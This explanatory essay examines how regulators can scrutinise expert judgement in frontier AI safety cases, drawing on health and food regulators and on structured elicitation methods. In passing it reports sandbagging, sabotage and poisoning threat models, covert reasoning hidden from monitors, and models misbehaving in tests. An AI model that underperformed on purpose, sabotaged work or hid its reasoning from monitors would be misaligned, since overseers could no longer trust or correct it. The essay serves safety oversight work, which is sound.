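# How regulators can scrutinise expert judgement in AI developers' safety cases

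## Safety cases, expert judgement and the sponsor's role

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice to the UK nuclear industry, which formally introduced it in 1965. The car industry, healthcare and others adopted it later. Interest in safety cases for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, grew quickly from 2024, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since written them into their safety policies.

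Some parts of a safety case rest on tests that anyone with access could repeat, but others rest on the beliefs of experts. The developer may well have chosen those experts, asked the questions and summarised the answers, so a reviewer has to decide how much weight to give their judgement. Health and food regulators have faced this problem for years, because drug and food companies also submit expert judgement they have paid for.

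A safety case differs from a folder of test results because it includes an argument. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) lists four components: the objective (what counts as safe enough), the argument that the system meets it, the evidence, and the scope (the conditions under which the argument holds). The reader starts by assuming that the system is unsafe, and the author has to persuade them otherwise. Older safety regulation mostly required companies to follow design rules. After a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that following rules gave companies little reason to examine the safety of their systems as a whole. Safety cases shifted that work to the company, which now writes the argument for its own product.

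### A short example

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, worked out how a developer might argue that a model is too weak at hacking to be dangerous. The top of their case looks roughly like this:

- Top claim: deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk.
  - Known attacks: the system would not make attackers better at conventional cyberattacks, even with no safeguards in place. Evidence: the model's scores on hacking tests.
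  - New attacks: the system poses no risk of novel kinds of cyberattack. Evidence: a monitoring programme, a procedure for revising the safety case, and an emergency procedure for taking the system offline.

For known attacks, the developer begins with the easiest routes to harm. For example, the model might help a technically literate person with no security training break into critical national infrastructure. The developer then picks tasks to represent this, such as "capture the flag" exercises, which involve finding a string of characters hidden in a target system. A score below the level of a cybersecurity apprentice supports the claim that the model can't give this help, as long as the tasks resemble real attacks and the testers tried hard enough to get the model to succeed. This inability argument only suits models that lack the skill, and Buhl and colleagues expected developers to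 need other arguments as models improved.

The developer writes the case. A reviewer, either a separate team inside the company or an outside body, then checks it, and a decision-maker uses it to decide whether to go ahead. Sometimes a regulator both reviews and decides. Where the law requires no approval, the company's executives decide. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) point out that these executives may have a limited technical background. Such executives will rely on whatever summary of the evidence they receive.

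Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for a safety case that rubber-stamps a decision. Feakins and colleagues think AI safety cases run that risk, mainly because developers tend to assemble them around release, whereas an engineer would start at the design stage and continue until the system is retired. They also object that, in the cyber example, the claim about new attacks is linked directly to its evidence, with no argument to explain why a monitoring programme and two procedures would mean "no risk".

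### Claims that nobody can measure

Barrett and colleagues had already sketched such an argument, using invented details for illustration. In their example, a new kind of attack would do limited damage partly because the developer would spot it and take the system offline within seven days. This claim breaks down into three others: monitoring detects every novel attack within one day, the developer then revises its safety case, and it takes the system offline within one day of the top claim becoming false. These are leaf claims, the lowest-level claims in the case, which evidence or judgement has to support directly.

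A reviewer can check the leaf claim "The model scored below the apprentice baseline" against the test results. But nothing the company has on file can establish the leaf claim "The company will take the system offline within one day". A successful drill shows that staff know how to shut the system down, but the claim also depends on a forecast that executives would give the order with revenue at stake. Goemans and colleagues list the strong incentive not to shut down as an open doubt about their own template.

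A claim may rest on judgement because it concerns future behaviour, or because it concerns attackers that no test can reproduce. Researchers can recruit volunteers and measure how much a model helps them, but volunteers do not have a criminal's motives or constraints, and a state intelligence service may hold a private collection of software flaws that no tester has seen. The template therefore allows experts to estimate how well a given type of attacker would do on the test tasks. Novel attacks are even harder to assess because they resemble nothing on record, so the developer may not be able to list them in advance, let alone test for them.

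Some events are too rare to count. Buhl and colleagues sketch an objective that the yearly probability of an event killing 1,000 or more people must stay below one in ten million. By the usual statistical rule of thumb, demonstrating this from experience alone at 95% confidence would take about 30 million years of operation without such an event. Goemans and colleagues declined to put a number on their top claim because, they argue, nobody can yet reliably evaluate a numerical threshold for frontier AI. That seems the more honest choice, but someone still has to judge whether the risk is "unacceptable".

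### Asking an expert properly

A developer could use several methods to get support for the claim that it would take its system offline within a day. A reader who sees only the phrase "experts agreed" cannot tell which method it used.

The head of security might give an informal opinion, such as an email reply saying that the company would certainly do it. The company might also survey sixty specialists and report that most of them agreed. Such a survey shows how opinion is spread among the people who replied, but nobody has checked that they all understood "offline" in the same way, or asked what they based their answers on. A senior manager might instead sign a page that states the claim. A sign-off usefully makes a named person answerable for a conclusion, but somebody else may have drafted that conclusion, and the signature doesn't indicate how probable the claim is.

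Expert elicitation is a procedure for collecting experts' judgements, usually as probabilities. It is structured when it follows a written protocol for selecting the experts, questioning them, combining their answers and reporting the result. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA)'s *Guidance on expert knowledge elicitation in food and feed safety risk assessment* (2014) describes a process that runs from defining the problem to documentation, and specifies who is responsible for managing each phase. For the shutdown claim, the organisers would first define "offline" and decide when timing starts, then ask each expert for a probability and the reasons for it.

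The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which evaluates treatments for the National Health Service (NHS) in England, makes these distinctions in its evaluation manual (NICE, 2022). It accepts expert elicitation where trials, other studies and registries have left a gap, and prefers structured methods because they are designed to minimise bias and give some indication of the uncertainty. It also warns that all elicited evidence, structured or not, carries a risk of bias and high uncertainty. NICE treats expert opinion as a separate category that may supplement, support or refute the data.

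Sources use "expert opinion" and "expert elicitation" differently, which can mislead. *Recommended methods for the collection of clinical expert judgment in rare diseases*, a paper on evidence for drug reimbursement, reserves "expert opinion" for qualitative information and "expert elicitation" for numbers. NICE allows opinion to be numerical too. NICE's usage is safer for a reviewer, since anyone can attach a percentage to a casual remark, and the reviewer can't tell from the percentage how the company obtained it.

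Companies that submit to NICE do not always meet the preferred standard. *Structured expert elicitation for long-term survival outcomes in health technology assessment* is a systematic review that also looked at recent cancer submissions to NICE. It found that consulting experts about long-term survival was common, but formal structured methods were less common and reports of the exercises often lacked detail.

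AI researchers also use the word "elicitation" in "capability elicitation", which means drawing out what a model can do, for instance by trying better prompts, giving the model tools such as a web browser, or training it further on examples of the task. If testers do this badly, the model looks weaker than it is, which Goemans and colleagues call underelicitation. They distinguish careless testing from "sandbagging", where the model deliberately underperforms. A safety case may need both capability elicitation, which produces test scores, and expert elicitation, which produces judgements. A test score supports a claim that the model cannot do something only if someone can vouch that the testers got the best out of it, and that may itself require expert judgement.

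### What the sponsor wants and what it knows

The sponsor, which in AI is the developer, is the company that wants approval and pays for or runs the evidence-gathering. The experts supply the judgements, and a facilitator runs the elicitation and questions them. A reviewer then assesses the result, and a decision-maker decides whether to approve. The concept of a safety case doesn't require these roles to be separate. A developer could ask its own staff for their judgements, have a colleague run the session, send the result to an internal review team and let its executives decide.

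The sponsor benefits if the experts judge its system safe. Barrett and colleagues describe writing a safety case as motivated reasoning, a term from psychology for thinking that is influenced by a goal. A developer may set out to show that its system is safe when it should be finding out whether it is. Goemans and colleagues raise a similar doubt about testing, where commercial pressure could lead evaluators to choose tasks that the model does badly on. An elicitation gives the sponsor more ways to influence the result, since it can decide whom to invite, how to word the question, which background papers the experts read, whether to go back to someone whose answer was inconvenient, and what goes into the summary. These choices can bias the result without anyone lying, for example if a manager looks for "people who really understand our system" and ends up with a panel of people who like it.

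Small influences on expert judgement can matter because the experts' probabilities are combined. Barrett and colleagues assign illustrative probabilities of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8 to the three leaf claims about detecting an attack, revising the case and going offline. If the claims are independent, and the assumption that links them holds, the chance that all three are true is 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 0.43. If a friendlier panel had put the chance of detecting every attack at 0.9 instead of 0.6, the result would rise to about 0.65, making the combined claim more likely true than false.

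Excluding the sponsor from the exercise would exclude the people who know most. Buhl and colleagues give this as one reason for having developers write safety cases. Expertise in frontier AI is concentrated in the companies, they learn about a new model first, and some of what they know is hard to convey even when the law obliges them to share information. But those with the most knowledge can also have a conflict of interest. In the case of the shutdown claim, the people best placed to judge whether the executives would really switch off a profitable model are those who work for them, and they may have the most to lose by saying the executives would not.

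Barrett and colleagues propose accepting the bias and countering it with challengers. The developer argues for safety as strongly as it can, then people inside and outside the company try to break the argument, much as a prosecutor answers a defence lawyer. Barrett and colleagues cite an outside review of a missile defence system that uncovered a risk of inadvertent launch. Someone involved attributed the discovery partly to the reviewers having no strong urge to confirm that the system was safe. This is only one anecdote, but it is believable. However, unlike a prosecutor, who can cross-examine witnesses, a challenger given only a two-paragraph summary of what eight experts thought can do little except doubt them.

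### Auditing an elicitation and running one

Four regulators have relevant experience. NICE recommends whether the NHS should fund a treatment. Australia's Pharmaceutical Benefits Advisory Committee (PBAC) advises the government on which medicines to subsidise, relying largely on submissions from the companies that sell them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medicines and oversees much of the food supply. A food company may convene its own experts, known as a GRAS panel, to judge whether an ingredient is "generally recognized as safe". EFSA gives the European Union scientific advice on risks in food and animal feed.

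NICE mostly audits expert judgement that companies have already elicited. NICE's *Developing the guidance* sets out the usual procedure for a medicine. The company submits its evidence, and NICE passes it to an external assessment group, an independent academic team that critiques it. If the submission is incomplete, NICE and the group can send the company questions and ask for further analyses. The group then writes its own report, and a committee considers both the report and the submission. By the time the group sees an elicitation, the company has already picked the experts and asked the questions, so the group has to reconstruct what was done from the record. PBAC is in much the same position.

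EFSA mostly runs its own exercises. Its experts sit on scientific panels and working groups, supported by EFSA staff, under an independence policy that EFSA's *External experts* calls rigorous. Sahlin et al. (2024), in *Online training courses on Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, report on twelve courses that taught elicitation methods to EFSA's staff and experts and to their counterparts in member states. In *Viral haemorrhagic septicaemia virus, infectious haematopoietic necrosis virus*, an assessment of how fish viruses might reach disease-free areas through eggs and gametes, each expert gave a range of probabilities for how well each protective measure works, and the assessors combined the ranges into a single distribution. For *Update of the risk assessment on emerging and novel brominated flame retardants*, the panel instead settled its probabilities by group discussion, which it found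 sufficient, and practical given the number of substances.

Some agencies use both approaches. The FDA reviews what companies send it and also convenes its own advisory committees. NICE's method depends on the product. For medical devices and diagnostics, companies make no evidence submission, and the external assessment group does the assessment itself, drawing on the literature, the companies' data and experts.

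AI developers currently run their own elicitation exercises, so an outside reviewer of a safety case is in roughly the same position as NICE's assessment group, usually with weaker powers to demand answers. Reviewers of AI safety cases can therefore learn from NICE and PBAC how to check someone else's work. EFSA's practice shows what a careful elicitation involves and offers a model for any AI regulator that wants to convene its own panel. Such a regulator would need well-informed experts who do not work for the developer, and they may be hard to find in frontier AI.

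## Where frontier AI safety cases depend on expert judgement

A reviewer has to find the expert judgements in a safety case before checking how the developer collected them. Some take up a whole section, and others are a single word in a summary table. Developers' published documents are a good place to look. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company issues a risk report every three to six months, which assesses the catastrophic risk from its models and serves much the same purpose as a safety case. Anthropic's own specialists draft the report, and the chief executive and one other officer decide whether it is adequate. OpenAI publishes safety documents called system cards with its new models. Both kinds of document are full of test results, but people chose the tests, decided what would count as a bad result and judged what the results showed overall.

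### Choosing threats and thresholds

Safety engineers normally begin by identifying hazards, as Feakins and colleagues describe, and a safety case will miss any danger that its author leaves out at this stage. Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* assessed four threats: sabotage by the company's own AI models, automated research and development, the production of known chemical or biological weapons, and the production of novel ones. The company gave sabotage priority because it believed, though not from any experiment, that the harm could come close to that of the very worst risks, and that such harm was at least plausible once models matched its own research scientists.

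OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) divides capabilities differently, into biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Anthropic has no separate threat model for cyberattacks. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called this odd in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), though he accepted that there is an argument that cyberattacks alone are not catastrophic enough. Outside assessors also choose which risks to examine. The evaluation organisation METR ran a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). It looked at misaligned AI agents working inside the companies, not at what customers might do with the models.

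A developer can also turn its choice of threats into an explicit claim. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes "threat modeling is sufficient" among the main claims of its argument about misalignment (roughly, a model acting in ways its developer would reject). Anthropic lists eight pathways to catastrophe, such as a model planting flaws in code or poisoning the training data of its successors. Mowshowitz rejects the claim because, he argues, a developer's answers to eight dangers it listed itself are weak evidence about a ninth it didn't think of.

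The developer then has to define a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a model needs stronger protections. Anthropic reworded two of its thresholds between April and July 2026 and set out the changes in the August report.

Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" threat actors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. It now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic illustrates this with a hypothetical team that has millions of dollars and some recent PhDs. A model is over the threshold if the team could use it to design and deploy a weapon from start to finish, but with only the best AI from 2023 would have had to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists.

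Anthropic says it made the change because the new wording tracks the danger better, and the new wording is certainly more detailed. But it may also have changed the conclusion. The Next Web reports that, in August, Anthropic said its models may give significant help to the relevant threat actors but do not meet the new threshold. A reader could fairly have concluded that the models had crossed the old one. The new threshold still can't be measured, either. Someone has to imagine what the team could do with the model and what it could do with the AI of 2023, then decide whether the model has done the specialist's job or only made it easier.

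The threshold for automated AI research looks more numerical. It is met if a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly have a lot to do with automation. In Anthropic's example of doubling, developers in a normal year use 3 times as much computing power and their algorithms become 3 times as efficient, a combined improvement of 9 times. Two normal years would bring 9 × 9 = 81 times, so progress has doubled if developers achieve that in a single year.

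Although the arithmetic is clear, the company has to estimate how fast progress would have been without AI's help, which nobody can observe, and then decide how much of any speed-up to credit to AI and how much to extra staff or chips. In July, Anthropic revised this threshold for the second time in just over three months. It decided that steady or slowing progress would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI, because the trend might well continue without accelerating. Anthropic concedes in its change log that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

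Mowshowitz now expects developers to rewrite a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that looks harmless, and to treat a model as having crossed if it is obviously dangerous but technically below the threshold. He would prefer them to keep to the original wording even when it seems silly, because people rushing towards a release will always find reasons why a crossing should not count. Publishing the wording at least lets outsiders compare one version with the next.

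### Has the model crossed the line?

In July 2025 OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks for a user. The *ChatGPT agent System Card* says the company had "decided to treat" the launch as High capability in biology and chemistry, which activated stricter safeguards. OpenAI was candid in calling this a decision, because test scores can inform the classification but people still have to make it.

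These decisions get harder as benchmarks saturate. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls a benchmark saturated when models score close to 100% on it. On SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix real software bugs, scores went from low single digits to saturation in two years.

Once a model passes the tests, the developer can no longer use them to argue that it is too weak to be dangerous. But passing doesn't show that the model is dangerous, because real research and attacks are messier than tests. A saturated benchmark also can't distinguish two models that both score 99%, even if one is much more capable. Until the developer writes harder tests, it has to rely on indirect signs and the impressions of people who use the model.

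Anthropic reached this point with automated R&D in 2026. In February it hoped to develop new assessment methods as the existing ones saturated. The Next Web reported that by August the company's clearest tests no longer registered gains in capability. Results on the remaining measures were mixed for Model 2, an unreleased model that Anthropic uses internally. It scored only about 1.5 points above Mythos 5, one of the company's strongest models, on Anthropic's capability index, a gap that Mowshowitz equates to about a month of progress. But on a test of how well models could stand in for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8% against 50.3% for Mythos 5. Anthropic had to decide which result mattered more, and concluded that AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast.

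METR had access to a private version of the August report and other non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), suggests why well-informed people could disagree about this. Much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very uncertain about it, so more access would not have settled the question.

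The decision also affects whether outsiders must check the company's work. Anthropic's policy requires outside review of a risk report when the report is significantly redacted and covers a model that Anthropic itself has concluded is over the automated R&D threshold. Otherwise, outside review is optional unless the company's oversight trust asks for it.

### Weapons, misuse and the final rating

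In February, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, could not yet help well-resourced groups produce novel chemical or biological weapons. It presented this conclusion as a judgement, beginning with the words "We judge". The model already had high levels of biology and chemistry knowledge, so the conclusion depended on what such a group would need besides that knowledge.

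OpenAI gave SecureBio, an outside group, access to GPT-6.2 Astra before releasing the model in November 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes mixed changes from earlier models and no "distinct step change" in biological capability. It also says that an early version with one layer of safeguards switched off rarely refused requests about evading biosecurity screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated version, which refused all of them. Anyone with the same access could rerun that test and count the refusals, but whether mixed scores amount to a step change is a matter of judgement, and competent biologists might well disagree.

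Developers also rely on judgement to decide whether a test resembles the danger people fear. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of EUREKA-Bench, an exploratory test of whether a model can invent new methods in computational biology. OpenAI worries that open-ended scientific creativity could lead to threatening research that is hard to anticipate, and it believes the test is a useful proxy for such creativity. OpenAI may be right, but a reviewer could not tell from the model's EUREKA-Bench scores alone.

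Forecasts of misuse are even harder, because they concern people the developer has never met. Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that their models will not make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Some forecasts can draw on a simulation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, forecasts misaligned behaviour by simulating how the company's coding agent is deployed internally. It is difficult to see how anyone could simulate would-be bioterrorists in the same way.

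In August, Anthropic had to correct one of its own judgements about misuse. The Next Web reports that for eleven months up to April 2026, the filters that should block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test the company's models. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Anthropic searched the transcripts with another of its models, which flagged 1,197 as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate safety testing. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, but thought other gaps of this kind were now more likely.

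In February the company rated the risk from known kinds of weapon as "very low but not negligible", but it now says the rating should have been "low". Its specialists had not considered that misuse could happen on the contractor platforms, so better estimates of the risks they did consider would not have helped. Records of actual misuse offer a partial check on such forecasts. The broadcaster WDBO reported that Anthropic had found unnamed actors trying to use its models for research that could have led to biological weapons. But a developer can only count the misuse it detects, and on the contractor platforms the fault that disabled the filters also disabled the logging.

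The overall rating sums up all these judgements in a few words. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk "very low, but not fully negligible". In February 2026 Anthropic's ratings ranged from "very low" for automated R&D to "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" for novel weapons. METR did not think that the February report adequately supported the "very low" rating for automated R&D (*Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*).

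In August Anthropic raised its misalignment rating from very low to low. According to The Next Web, the company thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", but it chose the higher rating to reflect its uncertainty after models had misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. Senior people argued on both sides. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, then gave METR's best guess, which was also "low", but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. The rating alone doesn't show this difference, which matters a great deal for the next, more capable model.

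### Putting numbers on the claims

The claims supporting the August misalignment rating also have verbal labels, such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely to be mitigated". These must be turned into numbers before anyone can combine them. Barrett and colleagues tried to do this for a small fragment of the cyber-misuse safety case. They define confidence as the degree of belief that the argument supports its claim, and keep it separate from any probability inside the claim. They give the example of a weather forecaster whose predictions of a sunny day are wrong one time in twenty, so the confidence in such a forecast is 95%.

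The fragment had seven components, all of which had to hold. Barrett and colleagues combined the components' probabilities in two ways. The product method multiplies them together. The sum-of-doubts method adds up the doubt in each component (100% minus its probability) and subtracts the total from 100%. To reach 95% confidence overall, they needed 99.3% confidence in every component. The product method then gives 95.2% (0.993 to the seventh power), and the sum-of-doubts method gives 95.1% (100% minus seven doubts of 0.7%).

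The first row below is their result, and the other two apply the same formulas to less confident experts.

| Confidence in each of seven components | Product | Sum of doubts |
|---|---|---|
| 99.3% | 95.2% | 95.1% |
| 97% | 80.8% | 79% |
| 90% | 47.8% | 30% |

An expert who is 99.3% sure expects to be wrong about once in 143 such claims, and one who is 97% sure about once in 33. It is doubtful that anyone can tell these levels of confidence apart when judging whether executives will switch off a profitable product, yet the difference lowers the combined probability from 95% to 81%. Barrett and colleagues suspect that such high confidence would be very hard to reach for claims about uncertain future events, and they expect a full safety case to be harder than a fragment. Multiplying fifty components at 99.3% each would give about 70%.

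The product is correct only if the claims are independent, meaning that learning one is false would not change the probability of the others. The sum of doubts doesn't need this assumption. If the individual probabilities are right, it gives a minimum for the probability that all the claims are true, however they are connected. Barrett and colleagues caution that their result applies to independent claims that must all be true.

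Claims in real safety cases are often connected. One of Anthropic's August claims is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, such as reasoning that monitors cannot see. As Mowshowitz points out, Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. When every claim has to hold, such connections can help, because claims that tend to be true or false together are more likely to all be true than multiplying their individual probabilities suggests. Connections are harmful when a developer relies on separate arguments to back each other up. Barrett and colleagues hope that confidence in a claim might improve if several different arguments supported it. If two independent arguments are each 80% likely to succeed, there is only a 4% chance that both fail. If the same hidden fault would make both fail, that chance could be as high as 20%.

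The total from such a calculation therefore deserves little trust. The exercise is still useful because it shows which doubts matter most and makes people write them down. Barrett and colleagues think it can improve a safety case even when the numbers are unreliable. Frontier AI also has no external standard for how much confidence is enough, so each developer decides for itself. Car and aircraft engineers, by contrast, have standards that match the amount of safety work to the level of risk.

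### Replacing the experts with language models

The leaf claims still need probabilities. Barrett and colleagues propose estimating them with a version of the Delphi method in which language models take the place of the experts. In the Delphi method, experts typically answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and then revise their own answers.

Barrett and colleagues argue that third parties have good reason to doubt experts' numerical estimates when nobody can repeat the process that produced them. A human panel can't simply repeat the exercise, because its members remember their earlier answers. With language models, a reviewer could give the same models the same prompts, check whether they produce the same probabilities, and read the reasoning that accompanies each one. The reviewer could also change the background information and see how much the answers change.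 Barrett and colleagues suggest that this approach deserves further investigation.

A repeatable answer can still be wrong. Language models learn from much of the same text, so several of them may give the same answer because they have picked up the same mistake. They also lack inside information about whether a particular company's executives would act on a warning. If the developer supplies that information, it has helped to shape the answer. A developer could also run the whole exercise fifty times in private and publish the most convenient result, which is harder to do with eight professors whose time is limited.

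Language models may be more useful as critics. The Next Web reports that Anthropic gave a copy of Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft misalignment section misrepresented or left out anything the company knew. The model's review, produced within 24 minutes, was largely favourable but described one part as "more reassuring than the full record supports". Anthropic published the criticisms and called them fair. The model had a conflict of interest, as it pointed out, because it was reviewing an assessment of models like itself. But someone with access to the record can check a specific criticism against it, which they can't do with a bare probability.

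### Declaring the assumptions

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, note that the safety plans of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all rely on evaluations, and argue that a reassuring evaluation means little unless certain assumptions hold. For an existing model, the three assumptions are that the evaluators have considered all the relevant ways it could cause harm, that the test tasks measure the dangerous tasks well enough that a model which fails the test could not succeed at the dangerous tasks by some other route, and that the evaluators have drawn out everything the model can do.

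Forecasts about future models need more assumptions. Developers plan to watch for precursor capabilities, which are milder abilities that should appear before the dangerous ones, and to stop when they see them. This works only if the precursors appear first, and early enough for someone to notice them. Barnett and Thiergart could find no rigorous justification for either assumption. They were more hopeful about misuse by people than about AI systems acting on their own. Evaluators can try to learn as much as human attackers know, but an AI system might find routes to harm that no human would think of.

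They propose that regulators make developers publish a list of these assumptions and justify each one, leaving out anything that would be dangerous to reveal. Third-party experts would then review the justifications. If a developer provided no list, or the reviewers found its reasons inadequate, development should stop.

Anthropic's contractor platforms show how a list of assumptions might help. If the company had been required in February to publish the claim "We have considered every route by which people can use our models without filters", along with its reasons, somebody who worked with the contractors might have objected. Third-party experts would still have to judge whether each justification was good enough, and Barnett and Thiergart want a very high probability that the assumptions hold before high-risk development continues. But those experts would not work for the developer, and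 they would know exactly which claims they were judging.

The requirement to stop is harder to accept. Barnett and Thiergart believed in 2024 that many of the assumptions could not yet be justified, so a regulator applying their rule strictly would probably have had to halt frontier development immediately. A government unwilling to do that could still require the list and the outside review.

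## How structured elicitation produces a probability and tests the experts

A regulator might want a probability for the claim that the company would take its system offline within a day of a new kind of attack. Asking experts how likely this is invites a vague answer, so a structured exercise starts from a quantity that somebody could observe, such as the number of hours between the security team confirming the attack and the last customer losing access. The experts describe their uncertainty about that number, and the organisers use their answers to calculate the probability that it is under 24.

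The statisticians Anthony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), one of the best-known protocols for structured elicitation. The figures in the shutdown example below are invented.

### From the dossier to a curve

The organisers first send every expert the same evidence dossier. For the shutdown question, it might contain the results of past drills, a log of real incidents, the policy on who can order a shutdown, and a note of what is still unknown. Sharing the same dossier makes it less likely that experts will disagree because one of them has seen a document the others haven't.

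The experts then receive training, because few engineers or doctors have been asked for a quartile before. They practise on a question with a known answer, such as the distance between two cities, and the facilitator warns them about common errors. Soares, Colson and colleagues (2024), in *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols*, describe two of these. Availability bias leads people to judge how probable an event is by how easily they can recall or imagine one. Anchoring leads them to stay too close to an initial number.

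The experts then write down their judgements privately. Each gives the lowest and highest plausible values first, to avoid anchoring on a best guess. They then give the median, the number of hours that the true figure is equally likely to fall above or below. The lower quartile splits the range below the median into two equally likely parts, and the upper quartile does the same above it. Experts can check these answers by imagining a bet. If an expert's quartiles are 6 and 24 hours, they should be equally happy to bet that the true figure lies inside or outside that range.

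Three experts might answer as follows.

| Expert | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Chance of 24 hours or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 hours | 12 hours | 24 hours | 75% |
| B | 4 hours | 8 hours | 16 hours | 86% |
| C | 12 hours | 36 hours | 108 hours | 40% |

Expert A's upper quartile is 24 hours, so A gives a 75% chance that the shutdown takes 24 hours or less. For B and C, the facilitator has to fit a curve to the three numbers. A lognormal curve is a reasonable choice for a delay, because it excludes negative times and has a long tail to the right. It becomes a bell curve when plotted against the logarithm of the time, and a bell curve's upper quartile lies 0.674 standard deviations above its median. B's upper quartile is twice the median, so one standard deviation on the log scale is ln 2 ÷ 0.674 = 1.03. The 24-hour deadline is three times B's median, so it lies ln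 3 ÷ 1.03 = 1.07 standard deviations above the median. B's probability of a shutdown within 24 hours is therefore 86%, the share of a bell curve below that point.

The choice of curve matters little near the middle of the distribution but a great deal in the tail. Under the lognormal, A's answers imply a chance of about 1 in 30,000 that the shutdown takes more than 30 days. SHELF's software also offers a curve with heavier tails, the log-Student-t, which fits A's three numbers equally well. At its standard setting, it puts the same chance at about 1 in 100. A never expressed a view on which curve is right. A reviewer who finds a very small probability in a safety case should therefore ask whether an expert judged it directly or whether it came from a curve fitted by a facilitator.

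### Discussion and the impartial observer

The facilitator now shows the group all three curves and asks for reasons, usually starting with the people furthest apart. C might explain that the company's last serious incident fell on a weekend and that it took two days to get the executives to agree. A and B may have thought little about this. They might tell C that the company has since authorised the duty engineer to shut the system down.

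In the process Soares and colleagues describe, the facilitator tries to reach consensus and, if it doesn't come naturally, asks the experts how a "rational impartial observer" would characterise the group's views. An expert can then accept a fair summary of the discussion without giving up a personal view. Suppose the group settles on a median of 18 hours, with quartiles of 9 and 36. A lognormal curve through those numbers gives a 61% chance of meeting the deadline. The facilitator reads this back to the group ("so you think there is a 39% chance that the company misses it?") and lets them revise their answers.

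Soares and colleagues cite a study by Ayers and colleagues that used SHELF to estimate how long people with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, would survive after a new cell therapy. A web application showed the experts the survival curve from a short trial, and they judged how it would continue. They answered individually, then met, saw one another's anonymised estimates and agreed on a group answer. This closely resembles the shutdown problem, because in both cases some data exist but the decision depends on what happens beyond them.

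Discussion lets experts correct each other's mistakes, but it also lets a confident or senior person sway the group. If the facilitator works for the sponsor, the wording of the "impartial" summary can also introduce bias. The private answers offer some protection because they show what each expert thought before the discussion.

### Delphi, IDEA and the Medical Research Council protocol

The Delphi method, which Barrett and colleagues would run with language models, keeps the experts apart, so they learn one another's views only from the summary between rounds. This stops senior colleagues from interrupting, but it also stops experts from asking one another follow-up questions. Traditional Delphi studies continue until the group reaches consensus. Soares and colleagues found that researchers had defined consensus as anything from 51% to 80% agreement, which lets an organiser stop when it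 suits them. EFSA's version prevents this by fixing the number of rounds beforehand and combining the final answers with a formula.

In one study that followed EFSA's version, three melanoma specialists estimated how many patients with advanced disease would develop particular secondary tumours within a set time. In the second round, they saw one another's anonymised answers and reasons. The researchers then averaged the three revised probability distributions.

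The same averaging, which statisticians call an equal-weight linear pool, works for the shutdown example. If A, B and C keep their private answers, the pooled chance of going offline within 24 hours is (75% + 86% + 40%) ÷ 3, or 67%, and the pooled median is about 13 hours. Averaging also preserves some of the disagreement. The pooled distribution gives a 6% chance that the shutdown takes more than a week, nearly all of it from C's answer.

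The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) combines features of both methods. The experts answer privately, discuss their answers with each other under a facilitator's guidance, and then answer privately again. A formula combines the second set of answers, so the experts don't have to agree.

The UK's Medical Research Council commissioned a protocol for health decisions, which Bojke, Soares and colleagues (2021) present in *Developing a reference protocol for structured expert elicitation in health-care decision-making*. They set out default choices but leave many details flexible. They recommend prioritising subject knowledge over statistical training when choosing experts, asking about things those experts could observe, and having each expert answer individually. They accept that a group may have to produce the probability distribution together when experts are hard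 to reach.

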